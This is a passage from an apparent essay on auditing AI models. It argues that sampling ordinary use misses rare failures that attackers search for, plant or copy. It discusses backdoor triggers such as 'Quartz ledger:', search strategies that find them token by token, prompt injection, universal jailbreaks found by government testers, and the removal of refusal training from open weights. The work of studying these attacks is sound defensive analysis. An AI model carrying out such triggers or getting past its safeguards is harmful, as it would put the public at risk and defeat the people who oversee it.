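The reply is a large concession, because it replaces the claim that one good sample before release is enough with a promise to keep sampling for as long as the model is in use. Somebody has to pay for that, keep the graders up to date and have the authority to withdraw a model that earns money. An outside auditor would need continuing access to recent conversations, which companies are reluctant to share even once. The respondent on O'Neil's blog who said that somebody has to keep checking the box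 had already accepted this duty, but a company that wants a certificate before launch may not have.

Staged release also means that some users will meet the failures first. A replayed conversation harms nobody, because no user sees the new reply, but a new kind of input can enter a sample only after somebody has sent it to the live model and received an answer. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, an auditor needs 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Those conversations will contain three failures on average, each of which happened to a person. That may be acceptable for an odd tone or a wrong capital, which a developer can correct by retraining. Staged release offers much less protection against failures that are both rare and severe. At 10,000 messages a day, a trial would have to run for 1,000 days, on average, to meet a failure that occurs once in ten million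 messages, and the developer would find out only after the harm was done.

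## When users search for inputs that fail

Staged release exposes failures that users encounter by accident, but some users search for failures deliberately. Suppose one message in a billion makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions. Someone typing an ordinary message has a one-in-a-billion chance of sending such a message. But someone who wants the instructions can keep trying different messages and, if they find one that works, send it as often as they like.

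The equal-rarity argument fails when users deliberately search for triggers. Under Srivastava's lemma, users and auditors have the same expected trigger rate because every input has probability ε of being a trigger, whoever sends it. This holds only if people choose their inputs without knowing anything about where the triggers are. Searchers choose each message based on the model's earlier answers. Once they find a trigger and send only that, δ for their messages is 1, however small ε was.

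### The average and the worst input within reach

Imagine two models. Model A has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given input. Model B always fails on one in every million inputs, with no pattern to which ones, and never fails on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Highest chance of failure on any one input | 0.1% | 100% |
| Tries for a 95% chance of a first failure | about 3,000 | about 3 million |
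| Tries for the same chance after someone shares an input that worked | about 3,000 | 1 |

An auditor who samples real use will find B a thousand times safer, and B is also harder for a lone searcher to break. But once one person publishes a trigger for B, anyone can make it fail on demand, while A is no easier to break than before. Neither the average nor the worst input is enough to rank the two models, so the auditor also has to ask how many tries a searcher can make and what the searcher already knows.

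Besides the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, which they call the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues define an aggregate risk. This is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n inputs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of input i. For 1,000 inputs, model A has a worst-query risk of only 0.1% but an aggregate risk of 63%. Model B usually scores zero on both, because a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including a trigger. Forecasts of either measure cover only attackers who don't adapt.

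Searchers can find a phrase much faster if they use the model's earlier answers to choose what to try next. Nobody could expect to guess all four tokens of "Quartz ledger:" at once. But suppose the tampered model's answers changed noticeably each time the searcher got the next token right, starting with the first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the searcher could then find the phrase one token at a time in at most 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 tries, or a little over two days at one try a second. An auditor drawing ordinary messages at random would be no more likely to find it, because it would be just as rare in them.

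If the answers give no such clues, the searcher will have as much trouble finding a failing input as the auditor does. This counts in favour of the deployment-distribution reply. If nobody can find a failing input within a realistic budget, the model will receive it only as often as it comes up in ordinary use, so a worst-case test that counts every possible input is too strict.

### People who plant, search for and copy triggers

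Whoever planted the backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:" needs only one message to activate it, and may not have to send that message themselves. If someone else's AI agent reads web pages or documents, the attacker can put the phrase in one and wait for the agent to read it. Attackers already hide instructions in material that models read, a technique known as prompt injection. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), these attacks have succeeded less often over time.

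Searchers don't know the trigger phrase when they start. If triggers had no pattern, one person trying 1,000 messages a day would need about 2,700 years on average to find a trigger that occurs in one message in a billion. Ten thousand people searching at that rate would need about 100 days. Real searchers are usually faster, because when a model almost complies with one request, they learn something about what to try next.

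Copiers need only to have seen a post. The table follows the one-in-a-billion input through a service that handles a billion messages a day.

| What has happened | Failures that day | Failure rate | Random messages an auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about the input | 1 on average | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| One person has found it and sends it 100 times | about 100 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
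| That person posts it, and 50,000 people each send it twice | about 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The model is the same in all three rows. If an audit of a million inputs before the post had found no failures, it would have given an upper bound of three failures in a million. The failure rate after the post is about 33 times that bound. This one input has become 100,000 times as common, although only one message in 10,000 has changed.

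Copying also makes the failure much easier for the developer to notice. If staff block the message six hours after the post and people send it at a steady rate, about 25,000 copies get through instead of 100,000. That may be good enough for rude jokes, but even one copy may be too many if the model responds with instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

### Attackers are users too

A behaviourist's best answer is that attackers are users, so their attempts belong in the sample. Recent conversations with any popular chatbot will include attempts to get round its safeguards, and a sample that leaves them out doesn't represent real use. Because such attempts may be a small share of traffic, the auditor can pick out conversations that look like attacks and test more of those.

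Replaying a sample of recent traffic against the next model works well for testing attacks that users copy. Once 50,000 people have tried a published attack, the sample will contain it, and the replay will show whether the attack still works.

Replaying recorded conversations works much less well when users are searching for inputs that fail. Suppose an attacker needed 40 messages to get past the old model's safeguards. If the new model refuses when the auditor replays one of those messages, the auditor learns that this sequence no longer works. But the attacker wrote every message after the first in response to the old model, and would have written different ones if the replies had been different. The recording doesn't include what the attacker would have tried after the new model refused.

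Developers also try to block the attacks they find in their records, so a test built from those attacks will consist largely of ones they have already addressed. If all 10,000 attacks in such a test fail, the rule of three puts the success rate for attacks of that kind below about three in 10,000. It gives no bound for new attacks that people invent to replace the ones that stopped working.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, promising on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day it was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft apologised. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Microsoft's Peter Lee as saying that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". A sample of ordinary chats would have contained few or no messages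 like the attackers'.

Tay doesn't fully support either side, however. Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, so anticipating attackers hadn't been enough either. And because Microsoft presented Tay as a system that learned from conversation, its attackers may have been changing the chatbot as well as finding faults in it. An auditor testing a model with fixed weights doesn't have to account for such changes.

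A behaviourist could also test the model with a sample of attackers instead of a sample of old attacks. Some companies already pay outsiders to report ways past their safeguards. Attackers can adapt to the new model, which recorded messages cannot do. But the sample is again too small to reliably find rare weaknesses. If each attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness, a trial with 20 of them has about a 2% chance of exposing it, while 10,000 equally skilled attackers will almost certainly find it after release. Hiring better attackers improves the odds, but the auditor is then no longer imitating typical users and is doing the adversarial testing that the reply was meant to make unnecessary.

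### How long safeguards last against experts

The UK AI Security Institute does this kind of testing for the British government. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of malicious requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

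A pass-or-fail audit by these experts would therefore have failed every system, so a buyer could not have used it to choose between them. The time the experts needed is much more informative. The report compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier model, while the later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

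These two results fit the distinction between users who copy known attacks and users who search for new ones. An auditor replaying known attacks could well have caught the earlier model's weakness, since it was public, but would probably have passed the later model, which took a new attack to break. The comparison covers only two models, and the institute tested them on one of the most heavily defended subjects.

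Protection elsewhere was uneven. Some recent systems failed against basic, publicly available attacks, and defences against requests outside biology were often much weaker. Models also answered some malicious requests without any attack, and a realistic sample is a fairly good way to find these failures. An auditor can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

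The *International AI Safety Report* update says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7% (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). An audit that allowed one try would then find that the safeguards held 93% of the time, even though an attacker with 43 tries would succeed 95% of the time. Real success rates surely vary more, because attackers learn from their failures and some systems are much weaker than others, but a result from one try can clearly mislead.

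Safeguards also change while people are testing them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the institute's tests of an OpenAI model released in 2026. Experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The published result therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards.

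Safeguards still have value. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also warns that its measure doesn't capture whether a model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. It thinks strong defences on the most capable models can delay misuse long enough for governments and others to prepare. A behaviourist could reasonably add that seven hours of expert work will put off most people. That is a good argument about how much protection is enough, but only people deliberately attacking the model could have measured the seven hours it relies on.

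### What searching requires from access

An auditor can search for inputs that fail through the same interface as a customer. Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have much more access, accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that some of the most effective involve people writing the prompts. The most successful tools in the AuditBench comparison were also black-box. Deliberate search is a strong objection to relying on realistic samples, but it doesn't show that auditors need to see inside the model.

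Gradients mainly save effort. In the example where each correct token of "Quartz ledger:" changed the answers, a black-box searcher might need 200,000 tries. An auditor with gradients could estimate from one calculation which of the 50,000 possible tokens would help most, and test only the best few. The estimate is rough because text changes by whole tokens, whereas the pixels of an image can be adjusted by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Some use many queries to estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights could compute directly.

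Activations are also numbers that an auditor can adjust by tiny amounts, so gradients are easier to use on them than on text. But the auditor may produce a failure using activations that no actual message would cause. Such a result is a reason to look for a matching message, but doesn't prove that one exists.

The saving matters because a team of five auditors with a month can't try as many ideas as thousands of users with a year. Better access could make up some of that difference. Casper and colleagues also find that combinations of attacks tend to uncover more weaknesses than any single method, and a white-box auditor has more methods to combine. White-box access also helps when a developer puts filters around a model. With black-box access, the auditor sees that a request failed but can't test the filter and the model separately, so they may not know what would happen if somebody got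 past the filter.

The case for giving auditors more than chat access is stronger when the developer publishes the weights, because users then have the gradients too. An auditor limited to a chat window would be testing the model with weaker tools than its attackers have. Users may not even need to search for inputs that make the model fail. The AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can undo a published model's refusal training with few resources, and that users can switch off any monitoring. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

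A planted trigger may escape all of these searches if only the complete phrase has any effect, and some cryptographic backdoors would stay hidden even from someone who has the weights. A failed search is still slightly reassuring, because if a skilled team with access to gradients found nothing, other searchers will probably struggle too. The remaining danger then comes from whoever planted the trigger and anyone they tell. How serious it is depends on who fine-tuned the model and what they could gain, which auditors can't learn by querying the model.

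### Which uses the law requires developers to test

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to assess the risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A published attack should easily count as foreseeable. Ten years after Tay, providers should also foresee that some users will search for new attacks, though a provider could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular one. Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" must also carry out and document adversarial testing.

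In 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first US law to require third-party audits for large AI developers. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

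Each of these companies has to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. Because this assessment is about what a model can do, a low failure rate on ordinary messages wouldn't be enough. The framework also has to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, which a sample of customers' messages would leave out.

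An independent third-party auditor has the narrower task of checking once a year whether the company has complied with these requirements. The bill doesn't list inputs for the auditor to try, or even require the auditor to run the model. If a company's framework relied mostly on replaying real conversations and the company followed it, the auditor might have little ground to object. Adversarial testing is more likely to happen under another part of the framework, where the company describes how it uses third parties to assess both risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

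The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The bill doesn't mention weights or gradients in this passage, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that they were necessary to check compliance. The company may require the auditor to review materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the company must publish a redacted copy. Readers should then be able to tell whether the auditor only reviewed paperwork or also included attacks on the model.

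No such audit is due yet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Congress could change them before then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 that state laws more protective than the bill should stand. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), several other federal proposals would require independent audits or evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November.
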